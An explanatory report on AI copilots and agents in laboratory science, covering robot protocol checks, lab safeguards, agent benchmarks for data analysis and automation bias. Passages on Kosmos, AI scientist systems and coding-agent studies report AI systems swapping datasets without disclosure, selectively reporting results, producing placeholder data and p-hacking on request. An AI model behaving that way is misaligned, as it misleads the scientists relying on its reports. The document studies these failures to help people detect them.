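*AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) presents 22 rules to catch such errors. One requires a fresh tip between any DNA sample and the no-template control. Another requires the robot to dispense protein standards from weakest to strongest, so that leftover protein affects the next standard less. Before a run, a language model reads the robot's code, the rules and a guide to the robot's commands, then lists the wells where the code breaks a rule.

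The researchers tested this in July 2026 on 24 protocols, 13 of which contained a planted error. All five models caught all 13 errors. Two of the other 11, which came from the robot maker's tutorials, turned out to contain real tip-reuse errors. The table shows how many of the remaining nine correct protocols each model wrongly flagged.

| Model | False alarms with the rules | False alarms without the rules |
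|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (open) | 1 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 2 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

The written rules mattered more than the choice of model. Ordinary software that searched the code for suspicious patterns missed five errors, four of them because it couldn't trace the logic from one part of the code to another.

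Each planted error broke one of the 22 rules, so the perfect detection rate applies only to errors that someone has already thought of. In everyday use, most flags would be false alarms, as with the software that checks written protocols. If one protocol in 20 had such an error, a model that flagged one correct protocol in nine would raise about two false alarms for every real error it caught. That is tolerable before a run, when checking an alarm takes a few minutes and no samples are at risk.

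### Watching the pipette

Even when the code is correct, a pipette tip can fall off or leave liquid behind. Robots from Hamilton and Tecan that cost $100,000 to $300,000 measure the pressure inside the pipette and compare it with the expected curve. The Opentrons OT-2, a cheaper robot common in university laboratories, has no such sensor, so AEGIS monitors it through a webcam.

For each well, AEGIS takes four pictures of the tip: drawing up liquid, moving, dispensing and leaving the well. A statistical model, fitted to 26 normal examples, tries to rebuild the pictures from the patterns it has learned. The worse the match, the higher the score:

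Anomaly score = sum of (actual pixel − rebuilt pixel)²

On recordings of planted failures, this method caught 23 of 36 faulty wells (64%) at the threshold used, but it also flagged six of the ten normal wells. The paper reports a precision, or share of flags that were right, of 79%, but 78% of the wells in the test were faulty, so flagging wells at random would have achieved about the same precision. The scores were more informative than the flags. A faulty well scored higher than a normal one about 80% of the time, so much of the difficulty lies in setting the threshold for a new plate.

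For this reason, the score alone can't stop the robot. AEGIS sends pictures of unusual wells to Claude Opus 4.7, which decides whether to pause. The researchers tested this on a real robot, with five runs for each liquid and fault. AEGIS uses the first six wells to set its threshold, and the researchers also tried having Claude examine every well after those.

| Planted fault | Caught when Claude saw unusual wells | Caught when Claude saw every well |
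|---|---|---|
| Some red or yellow dye stayed in the tip | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Some water stayed in the tip | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| The tip drew up no dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| The tip was missing | 5 of 5 | Not tested separately |

One false pause occurred on a normal well, in a run with water. Checking every well would have cost $10.33 per plate instead of $1.63. Checking helped with leftover dye, which is easy to see, but not with a tip that drew up nothing, because an empty tip looks the same whether it has dispensed its liquid or never held any.

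The biologist's PCR would be a poor fit for this camera because her reagents are colourless and she needs a small pipette for some of them. The statistical method caught only 31% of the failures in recordings of a pipette for volumes up to 20 microlitres. The robot also took about 13 seconds to stop after a fault. If it is using one tip for several wells, it may reach the next well before it stops.

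### Adapting recipes to a furnace

Haozhe Wang's group at Duke University grows crystals one layer thick by chemical vapour deposition, in which hot vapours react and settle on a surface inside a furnace. Published recipes often fail in another furnace because its size, gas flow or layout differs, so students may spend months adjusting them.

The group worked with Google on part of Schmidgall and colleagues' *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (2026). According to 机器之心Pro's *惊！AI开始亲自动手做实验了* (2026), a Chinese account of the paper, the researchers told Gemini 3 Deep Think what equipment and chemicals they had and how the furnace was built, but not which recipe to use. Within minutes, the model chose the gas flows, the temperature curve, and the amounts and positions of the starting materials. It then converted this recipe into machine code for the furnace.

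All three semiconductors the group tried (MoS₂, MoSe₂ and WS₂) grew as single layers on the first attempt, in experiments that took about an hour. The group had never before grown two of the three in this furnace. At least five repeat runs confirmed the results. This is impressive because such recipes can take months to develop. But these materials are well studied and have many published methods, so the result is evidence that a model can adapt known recipes to a particular furnace, not that it can invent new ones. Newer Gemini models have since come out.

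The furnace was only semi-automated, and Wang told 孙滔 for *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI* (2026) that the process was not a fully closed loop, because people were still very important to it.

The researchers had a larger role in a second project, a search for a safer way to make a layered material called an MXene. The usual methods involve corrosive or toxic chemicals. Co-Scientist generated 272 candidate recipes, and the researchers chose from the highest-ranked ones and improved them over 25 rounds of experiments. They obtained a layered material that resembles the MXene they wanted, though Schmidgall and colleagues have not yet confirmed its atomic structure.

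When the group tried to repeat the result, only 11.5% of runs worked, mainly because oxygen was leaking into the furnace past worn rubber seals. After people cleaned the quartz tube, replaced the seals and improved the maintenance routine, the success rate rose to 68%. A copilot that had received only the failed results might well have changed the recipe instead of suggesting a furnace check.

### What breaks and who repairs it

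The A-Lab at Berkeley, which makes and tests new materials, runs through the night with no one in the room. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty container of starting material can stop it. The robots can't always recover by themselves, so the system sends an email and a Slack message to a graduate student, who may log in from bed, check the cameras and try to fix the problem. Some equipment is also hard to automate. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

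A jam is easier to notice than an error in interpreting results. In 2023, the A-Lab's researchers reported in *Nature* that the lab had made dozens of new materials within days. They later corrected the paper after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. Equipment alarms would not have caught this, because the robots were working as intended. The lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, so people have far more results to interpret.

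Princeton's AI system Qumus takes requests in plain language and has used a robotic mini-lab to make graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Run Robot Lab Creates Graphene and Builds Quantum Devices* (2026).

### Safeguards for an automated run

A laboratory needs several safeguards because each catches different errors. The table lists them in the order a laboratory would set them up and use them.

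| Safeguard | What it catches | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits built into the hardware | Dangerous heat, pressure or movement, even if the software fails | A harmful setting within the limits |
| Permitted ranges in the software | Mistyped values and wrong units | A plausible wrong value, such as 65°C instead of 58°C |
| Simulation, with a check against assay rules | Missing equipment, impossible movements, overfilled wells, reused tips | Faults in the real equipment, and errors that no rule covers |
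| A run with water or blanks | Misaligned plates, dripping tips, missed wells | Carried-over DNA, and problems that only real samples cause |
| Human approval before an irreversible step | The wrong goal or the wrong plate | Anything the person can't see or doesn't check |
| Monitoring during the run | Missing tips, failed transfers, jams | Faults that the sensors can't detect |
| A stop control | Nothing by itself, but it limits the damage from an error someone has noticed | Errors that nobody notices |

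Hardware limits should work independently of the agent. An oven with a separate thermal cut-out will switch off at a set temperature whatever the agent commands. If the agent can change the limit through software, the same mistake that produces a dangerous setting could also remove the protection against it. The software should also restrict settings to ranges as narrow as the experiment allows. A thermal cycler can reach 98°C, but a protocol may only need 55 to 60°C for the step in which primers bind.

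For the run with water, a balance gives a quick check. If the robot is supposed to put 20 microlitres into each of 96 wells, the plate should gain 1.92 grams, since a microlitre of water weighs about a milligram. A gain of only 1.72 grams means about ten wells' worth of liquid is missing, with a little of the loss due to evaporation. But the total can be right even if one well received too much and another too little. Coloured water and a plate reader, which measures how much light each well absorbs, would reveal such errors.

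A pilot run with water can't show that the control in the biologist's PCR gets contaminated, because water contains no DNA for the tip to carry over. The rule check can catch the error in the code that causes this. Another pilot run, with spare DNA and several no-template controls, may also catch it if the controls come right after DNA samples, as they do in the real run.

Approval is most useful just before the robot opens the real samples. The biologist should see the volumes and a map of the plate, compare the labels on the deck with the plan, and confirm that the experiment still answers her question. A yes-or-no prompt alone doesn't give her enough information to do this.

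Someone also has to decide in advance what should happen when a run is stopped. A software pause may let the robot finish its current step, while an emergency button that cuts the power can leave samples half processed. A hot furnace may need its gas to keep flowing while it cools. For an overnight run, the laboratory should name a person who will receive the alerts, can stop the equipment remotely and knows who can get to the room if the remote stop fails.

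## Analysing data and writing analysis code

Many scientists now ask a copilot to write the code that analyses their data, and some let a coding agent run it too. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 social scientists, found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research, particularly for writing code and editing prose, but only 20% had adopted coding agents.

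An analysis can go wrong in its code, its method or its conclusion. The table gives an example of each from the biologist's comparison of glioma cells with and without the drug.

| Layer | Question | Example of an error | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Does the program do what she asked? | It swaps the "treated" and "untreated" labels | A test with a known answer |
| Method | Does the statistical test suit the data? | It counts three readings from one dish as three separate dishes | Someone who knows how she ran the experiment |
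| Conclusion | Does the claim follow from the numbers? | A gene is more active in treated cells, so the summary says it causes resistance | Another experiment |

A software test runs a program on a given input and compares the output with the right answer. This works well for checking code, but a program can pass every test and still analyse the data wrongly, for example by failing to group readings from the same dish. The data file may not show which readings belong together. Software tests also can't check the written conclusion, because it isn't a program. If the copilot writes both the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding of the request.

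Many errors in analysis code don't cause a crash. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) compared agents with ordinary chatbots in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*. Using an agent removed almost all the failures in which the script didn't run or didn't return every result, but only about half of those in which it ran and returned a wrong value. Most of the remaining failures were therefore wrong values, so a script that runs and returns every result still needs checking.

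### How well agents carry out an analysis

In BixBench, a test from FutureHouse and its collaborators, agents analyse real biological data and report a specific result, such as a gene or a count. Version 1.5 contains 54 analysis scenarios, according to *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026), and an AI judge compares each open-ended answer with an expert's. BixBench also has a multiple-choice version, and scores are comparable only if the format is the same. In September 2026, the *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) ranked its own system, Bioinfoysis, first on its leaderboard with 82.4% (169 of 205 questions), 7.3 percentage points ahead of the next system.

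Scores are much lower when the agent has to carry out a whole study. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, gave 13 models the raw data and methods from 20 published studies and asked them to recreate 138 of the results, such as tables of gene activity. A result passed if it was close enough to the published one to keep its main biological meaning, based on a threshold that experts helped set. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score, 48%, followed by Kimi K3 at 47%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

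Claude Opus 5 scored only 41%, partly because it saved some results in the wrong format, which a scientist could fix quickly. It is more worrying that agents stopped early, repeated the same failed step or produced placeholder data. All three problems were more common in the lowest-scoring attempts. A table of placeholder data can look finished, so scientists should check that every output comes from their own files.

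Models did much worse on larger datasets, averaging 10% on studies with more than 100 gigabytes of raw data and 37% on those with less than 50. Results at least three steps from the raw data passed 24% of the time, compared with 36% for those one or two steps away. Asking for one step at a time and checking each table before going on should therefore help, although Koch and colleagues did not test this.

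These scores mainly measure the code layer, because the instructions specified which methods to use. Results in social science are similar. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the analyses in 48 papers whose results people had already reproduced. The three best agents' estimates had the same sign as the originals more than 85% of the time and fell within the originals' 95% confidence intervals more than 70% of the time. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) gave agents the original code as well as the data. It concluded that agents are becoming reliable at running established analyses, but left the choice of method for future work.

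Biomni, a research assistant from Stanford University, combines a language model with biomedical tools and databases. The headline of Moran's *AI co-scientist performs biomedical research 'at expert level' in less time* (2026) is favourable, but one product's score may not apply to another that uses the same model. *BIABench* (2026) cites a study called BiomniBench, which grades every step of a biomedical analysis against criteria written by experts. In that study, scores differed more between harnesses (the software around the model) than between generations of models. A laboratory should therefore test the product it will use.

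### The audit of Kosmos

Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a broad research goal and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers, then writes several reports that link each statement to code or a paper. Nobody is likely to read all that code, so the reports need to be accurate.

In *Kosmos* (2025), Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three reports. The experts did not see the supporting code or citations, so they had to reproduce each result with their own analysis or look for support in the literature. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

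| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| **All** | **81 of 102** | **79.4%** |

Interpretation was clearly the weakest area in this sample, but 19 statements are too few for a precise rate, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 80%. The company chose the three reports, and both the sample and the system date from 2025, so the audit is weak evidence of how accurate current systems are. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Evaluators also found its claims too strong, a problem it shares with literature reports.

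In one of the company's own examples, a good analysis led to a doubtful conclusion. Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of cooled mice, and for the 15 chemicals that changed most, its estimates almost exactly matched those of the original researchers. It then concluded that the cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making new ones. But ruling out new production would require measuring how fast each chemical forms, and the data gave only the amounts at a single moment, a problem that no test of the code would have found.

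Each discovery in a Kosmos report contains about 25 claims. At the audited error rate, around five would be wrong, and the scientist wouldn't know which.

### Hidden failures in AI scientist systems

Some systems carry out a whole computing project, from the idea to the finished paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four flaws that someone reading the systems' papers might miss. They invented a task in which a program learns a hidden rule for sorting strings of coloured shapes, so the systems couldn't have seen the answers in their training text.

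A method looks better if its developer tests it only on easy benchmarks. Luo and colleagues gave AI research systems a list of 20 datasets of varying difficulty, under random names and in random order, and asked them to choose four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly at first, but when the best previous scores were shown, the share of its choices that came from the easiest fifth of the datasets rose from 18.0% to 47.1%.

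A model should not learn from the data used to test it, because it could memorise the answers. To detect this problem, known as data leakage, the researchers gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label. With 20% wrong, even a program that had learned the true rule would score only about 80%, so a much higher score would suggest that it had trained on the test data. Neither system did this. But The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97% to 100% in four of its 20 runs, because it had replaced the dataset with its own or used only part of it. The finished papers did not always disclose this.

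**Misused metrics.** Luo and colleagues defined two equally good metrics for the task, then made one of them look worse. The systems did not simply report the more flattering one. But when one particular metric was listed first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 sometimes replaced both metrics with one nobody had asked for.

To test for selective reporting, the researchers took five versions of a project, from best to worst, and reversed their test scores while leaving the training and validation scores alone. A system that chose properly, without using the test scores, would choose the same version before and after the swap. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst version before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%. Choosing the version with the best test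 score makes a method look better than it is, because part of that score is luck.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an AI checker could find these flaws. For each flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half of them flawed, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash examine each project twice, first with only the paper, then also with the code and the logs of everything the system had done. The table shows how often it was right; guessing would be right 50% of the time.

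| Flaw | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| **All** | **51.4%** | **74.0%** |

The checker did no better than chance when it had only the paper. Adding the logs and code helped a great deal, but the checker still flagged 30% of the sound projects. In a hundred projects, ten of them flawed, it would catch about eight of the flawed ones and wrongly flag 27 sound ones. The result for data leakage may also be too optimistic, because the researchers added that flaw by hand and edited the logs to match, and real leaks may leave less evidence. The checker and both systems are old, so newer ones may do better, but no checker can find a discarded result in a paper that doesn't mention it. A scientist who delegates an analysis should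 therefore save the logs and the failed attempts along with the final code.

### Selective analysis

Suppose a scientist tests 20 unrelated ideas, all of them false, and accepts any result with a p-value below 0.05. For k independent tests with a false-positive rate of α, here 0.05:

Chance of at least one false positive = 1 − (1 − α)^k

If a scientist runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and there is no real effect, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The chance is the same when 20 laboratories each test the same false hypothesis once. If she reports only the test that worked, readers will think the risk was 5%. Researchers call it p-hacking when someone keeps trying reasonable variations of an analysis until one is significant. Variations on one dataset are not independent, so the risk still grows with each one, but more slowly than it would for independent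 tests.

An agent can test many relationships in minutes and report one that may be due to chance, even when nobody intends to mislead. Kucharski, in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, gave Claude Code behavioural data on 100 people and asked whether there were interesting patterns. It tested all pairs of variables and reported that people with more education took part in fewer leisure activities, with a p-value of 0.019. If the dataset had only ten variables, there would be 45 pairs, and 45 independent tests of pure noise would produce at least one p-value of 0.019 or lower 58% of the time. The agent reported that it had searched every pair, but that detail is easily lost when someone copies the finding into a paper.

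Trying many variations of an analysis is useful if the scientist reports them all, but summarising them is difficult. Jessica (2026), in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, had Claude Code reanalyse one of her studies with different statistical choices. It worked much faster than she could have, then reported the percentage of versions in which the result was significant. That percentage has little meaning because the versions aren't a random sample of anything. If six of ten versions are significant, adding ten near-copies of one of those six raises the share from 60% to 80% without any new evidence.

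### What happens when someone asks for a result

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) argues that reliable analysis requires both the skill to find the truth and the integrity to let only the evidence shape the conclusion. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues tested how easily a prompt could sway two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5.

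Claude Code and Codex, two AI agents, analysed survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Earlier, 73 teams of researchers had studied the same question with the same data and reached very different estimates. Each agent did the analysis from scratch 20 times. Claude Code tried an average of 53 statistical models per run and Codex tried 18, while a sample of the human teams averaged 16. Both agents' estimates were broadly similar to the human teams', and most showed no clear effect.

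The researchers then repeated the runs with an added instruction to explore defensible alternatives and choose the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The table shows what changed.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis, normal prompt | 18.7% | 23.4% |
| The same, when told to select supporting results | 26.0% | 24.7% |
| Runs that concluded the hypothesis was right, normal prompt | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
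| The same, when told to select supporting results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but its conclusions reversed. In 12 of the 20 runs, it didn't specify in its plan what result would count as support, and it then found support in at least ten of those runs. In one run, it settled on its own rule that 16 of 18 estimates in the right direction was enough.

The agents were partly doing what they were told, since the prompt openly asked for biased selection. Few scientists would write such a prompt, but "find the strongest evidence for my hypothesis" is not very different. A milder prompt, which cast the agent as a social scientist who already believed the hypothesis, had little effect. 5 of 20 Claude Code runs and 4 of 20 Codex runs supported the hypothesis, which is within the range of chance. The study covers one question and two agents whose models now have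 newer versions, but it is still good reason to read the estimates themselves and to decide what will count as support before seeing them.

Scientists have long guarded against selective analysis by preregistering, which means publishing the plan before collecting the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that when a study uses a language model as part of its method, a researcher can run the model, look at the result and adjust the analysis as often as she likes before registering anything. As its title suggests, the paper proposes registering the plan for a model that has not been released yet.

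Plans written in advance can also help agents that work alone. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes a preregistration report, recruits people online, analyses the data and drafts the paper. Its three psychology studies drew on 288 participants, and all three found little or no relationship between the abilities they compared. An agent looking for significant results could probably have found some in that much data. But two of the studies reused data from the first, most of the researchers work for the company that built the system, and they did not test the system without a plan. They also found it weaker at interpreting results than at running the studies.

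### From correlation to advice

If a gene is more active in glioma cells that survive a drug, it may protect them, or the drug may stress the cells and switch the gene on as a side effect. A copilot that can explain the difference between these explanations may still fail to mention it when someone asks what to do next.

Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models six business scenarios in which two things were correlated but the data couldn't show that one caused the other. In one, firms that adopted AI had lower labour costs, but their size or industry might explain the difference. Half the prompts asked the model to examine the data academically, and half asked for advice to present at a management meeting. An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation. In a second experiment, Okumura followed each piece of advice with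 a request to reconsider it "from the perspective of causal relationships".

| Model | Cautious when examining the data | Cautious when giving advice | Cautious after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

The gap is large, but the academic prompt also asked the models to consider causal relationships. The experiment therefore shows that these models can discuss the problem when someone raises it but seldom raise it themselves, not that an academic tone makes them careful. Of the 35 cautious answers in the advice column, 34 came from the one scenario that asked "How should we judge this?" instead of requesting a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 scored all the answers, including its own, and Okumura checked only 50 of them by hand. None of the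 scenarios involved laboratory data, and all four models have newer versions.

Before asking a copilot which gene to target, a biologist can ask it what else could explain the result and which experiment would distinguish between the explanations.

### Checking one analysis

In this invented example, the biologist grows glioma cells in 12 dishes and adds the drug to six of them. She takes three RNA samples from each dish, which gives 36 readings for each of 10,000 genes. Her copilot writes code that compares the 18 treated readings with the 18 untreated ones.

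**She looks at the raw data first.** She counts the readings, plots a few genes and looks for impossible or repeated values. This reveals missing samples, mixed units and codes that stand for missing data. In the immigration study, one survey file used 999,996 for people who had not given their income. If the true average were 30,000 and 1% of people had that code, treating the code as an income would raise the average to about 39,700. This check would miss a wrong value that looks normal.

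**The scientist settles the analysis plan before anyone compares the groups.** The plan states the statistical test, the threshold, the reasons for dropping a sample and what result would count against her hypothesis. With 10,000 genes and a threshold of 0.05, about 500 would pass by chance even if the drug did nothing, so the plan also needs a correction for the number of tests. A colleague who knows statistics should read the plan before the comparison begins, because checking the final code against it will reveal choices that changed after the results came in, but not flaws in the plan itself.

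**The code then runs on simulated data.** The biologist has software generate three readings for each of 12 imaginary dishes, with 100 genes that the drug doubles and 9,900 that it leaves alone. If the code reports that the 100 genes halved, it has swapped the labels. About 495 of the unchanged genes should pass the 0.05 threshold by chance, but the copilot's code passes roughly 2,500 because it treats readings from the same dish as independent when they resemble one another. In this example, four fifths of the variation is between dishes, which raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 25%. Averaging the three readings from each dish, then comparing the two groups of six dishes, solves the problem.

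The simulation revealed an error in the method only because she had built differences between dishes into the simulated data. Fung similarly simulated a fading vibration with a damping rate of 0.35 and added random noise. The AI-written code recovered a rate of 0.349932, and its 95% intervals contained the true values of all five quantities it estimated. Repeating such a simulation many times is a stronger test, since each 95% interval should miss the true value in about one run in 20.

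**Shuffling the labels** tests the code on her real data. She randomly labels six of the 12 dishes "treated" and the other six "untreated", reruns the whole analysis from the raw files, and repeats this many times. There are 924 possible ways to assign the labels. If the shuffled labels usually give about as many significant genes as the real ones, she has no good evidence that the drug did anything. The three readings from each dish must keep the same label, because shuffling all 36 readings separately would hide the error that showed up in the simulation.

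Shuffling the labels also reveals some kinds of data leakage. Suppose the copilot picks the 50 genes that differ most between the groups and then uses the same dishes to test how well those genes identify treated cells. The same procedure will seem to succeed even with random labels. But shuffling won't reveal swapped labels, or a difference caused by processing all the treated dishes on Monday and the others on Tuesday.

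**A colleague reproduces one figure independently.** He gets the raw files and the written plan, but not the code. Small differences between the two figures are normal, but a large one reveals a bug or an instruction that the two people understood differently. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave agents only the written methods of a published study, at most about 1% of the results matched exactly, while 69% of Claude Code's results and 78% of Codex's agreed on direction and significance. With the original code, every result matched. The colleague could use a different copilot, though it might misread the plan in the same way.

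**Finally, she reads every exclusion.** The code should list each reading, gene and dish it removed, why, and how many were left after each step. Here it dropped one untreated dish as an outlier, although her plan had no rule for removing outliers. She checks her notebook and finds no fault with the dish, such as contamination, so she puts it back and reruns the analysis. If a gene is significant only without that dish, she shouldn't build her next experiment on it.

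A gene that passes all these checks responds to the drug, at least in these cells. To find out whether it also helps them survive, she would have to silence the gene and count the surviving cells.

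## Why people miss errors they are supposed to catch

Most checks on a copilot's work depend on a person noticing errors. People often miss them, even when the evidence is in front of them, which is how invented references get past both authors and reviewers. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that human review of AI output works only if people do it effectively and consistently, and they don't always.

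### Two kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. It leads to errors of commission, where people act on a system's wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

A biologist makes an error of commission if she follows her copilot's draft and adds ten times too much primer when she could have checked the amount in her laboratory's own protocol. She makes an error of omission if a reviewer agent flags two doubtful citations in her literature summary and she corrects both without checking the rest, missing a third that cites a nonexistent paper.

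People sometimes accept wrong answers for reasons other than automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* limits errors of commission to cases where the person had information that contradicted the advice. A biologist who can't read Python would miss swapped labels whether an AI or a colleague wrote the code, because she lacks the skill to find them. A student whose cells will die in ten minutes would skip the check no matter who wrote the protocol, because he lacks time. Trust can also be justified. If a unit converter has been right a thousand times, a chemist has good reason to stop checking it, even if the next conversion is wrong.

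A comparison with people who work without the system separates its effect from a general lack of time or skill:

Harm from wrong advice = error rate with wrong advice − error rate with no advice

Both groups need the same tasks and the same amount of time. The difference between the groups doesn't show whether their trust in the advice was reasonable, because that also depends on how often the advice is right.

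### Attention, rare errors and fluent text

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, the failure to watch an automated system closely enough. They concluded that attention plays a central part in both. Complacency appears when other work competes for attention, as when a scientist writes a grant application while a robot fills her plates. Both problems affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice didn't eliminate complacency, and automation bias affected teams as well as individuals.

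Scientists have limited attention, and each correct output gives them another reason to focus on something else. If a copilot makes a consequential error in one output in a hundred, a scientist who carefully checks 50 outputs has a 61% chance of finding no such errors. She may then reasonably wonder whether to check the next one.

A more accurate copilot can leave fewer errors in the final work even if people check it less carefully. In the invented example of a protocol for irreplaceable samples, 3% of the copilot's drafts still contained an error after checking. If a better model made errors in only 2% of drafts, fewer flawed drafts would get through even if the checker caught none. The danger is that, after a long run of good results, she will hand over riskier tasks, where the model makes errors more often or a missed error does more harm.

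An agent's failure to ask questions can also mislead people. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, gave an agent based on GPT-5 mini a tool for asking the user questions and instructions that encouraged it to seek feedback. Over ten research tasks it asked one question, and it tended to make assumptions instead, even when important resources were unavailable. The test was small and the model now has successors, but the result is a good reason not to take a lack of questions as a sign that all went well.

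Fluent writing may make errors harder to notice. Colleagues often write vaguely when they are unsure, but a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the concern about fluency plausible but found no study that tested it directly. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites related work in which people with fluent AI assistance felt they understood the material well but learned the least.

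### Professionals who received wrong advice

The best experiments on wrong AI advice come from medicine, where researchers can compare each decision with a known diagnosis. In a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on using language models and evaluating their output. Half could consult correct recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The others could consult recommendations that the researchers had altered to include errors in three of the six cases.

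*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since half the cases contained no planted error, the loss on the flawed ones was probably about 28 points. This effect is large, especially because consulting the advice was optional and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

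But nobody in the trial worked without AI. On the flawed cases, the physicians may have been misled, and they also lacked the help that correct advice gave the other group. The trial is strong evidence that bad advice leads to worse decisions than good advice, but it doesn't show how much worse bad advice is than no advice.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that included a baseline, which makes it closer to a direct measure of harm. Correct AI advice made participants far more likely to decide correctly, while wrong advice pushed their accuracy significantly below the baseline.

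In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether the form of the advice affects how accurately doctors diagnose. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in place.

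| Form of advice | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Change in radiologists' accuracy, in percentage points (95% interval) | Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to +11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first | +2.5 (−4.0 to +9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 (+5.3 to +19.2) | 30% |

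The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong. Radiologists who saw the ranked list followed wrong advice much more often than the other radiologists did. A list of alternatives may make them think somebody has already considered the other possibilities.

The wrong diagnoses differed between groups, though. GPT-4 was wrong on five of the 20 cases when it gave a single diagnosis, seven when it gave a list and four when it reasoned step by step, so the list's mistakes may have been more convincing. Some radiologists might have reached the same wrong diagnosis without GPT-4. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. Part of its benefit may have come from better answers rather than better explanations. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

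*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but they still misrated most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

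Evidence of automation bias is weaker in more realistic settings. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine used paid online workers who had little reason to be careful. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, software couldn't distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, so the doctors evidently weren't copying the chatbot's text. But nobody planted errors in the chatbot's output, so the trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught one.

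### What carries over to research

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial that gave working scientists wrong AI advice in their own field and measured how often they accepted it. Emami and colleagues note that the cost of studies with people limits research on human–AI teams. They also found that most "AI scientist" systems leave people to set goals and check the work, so these systems depend on people's ability to catch errors, which hardly anyone has measured.

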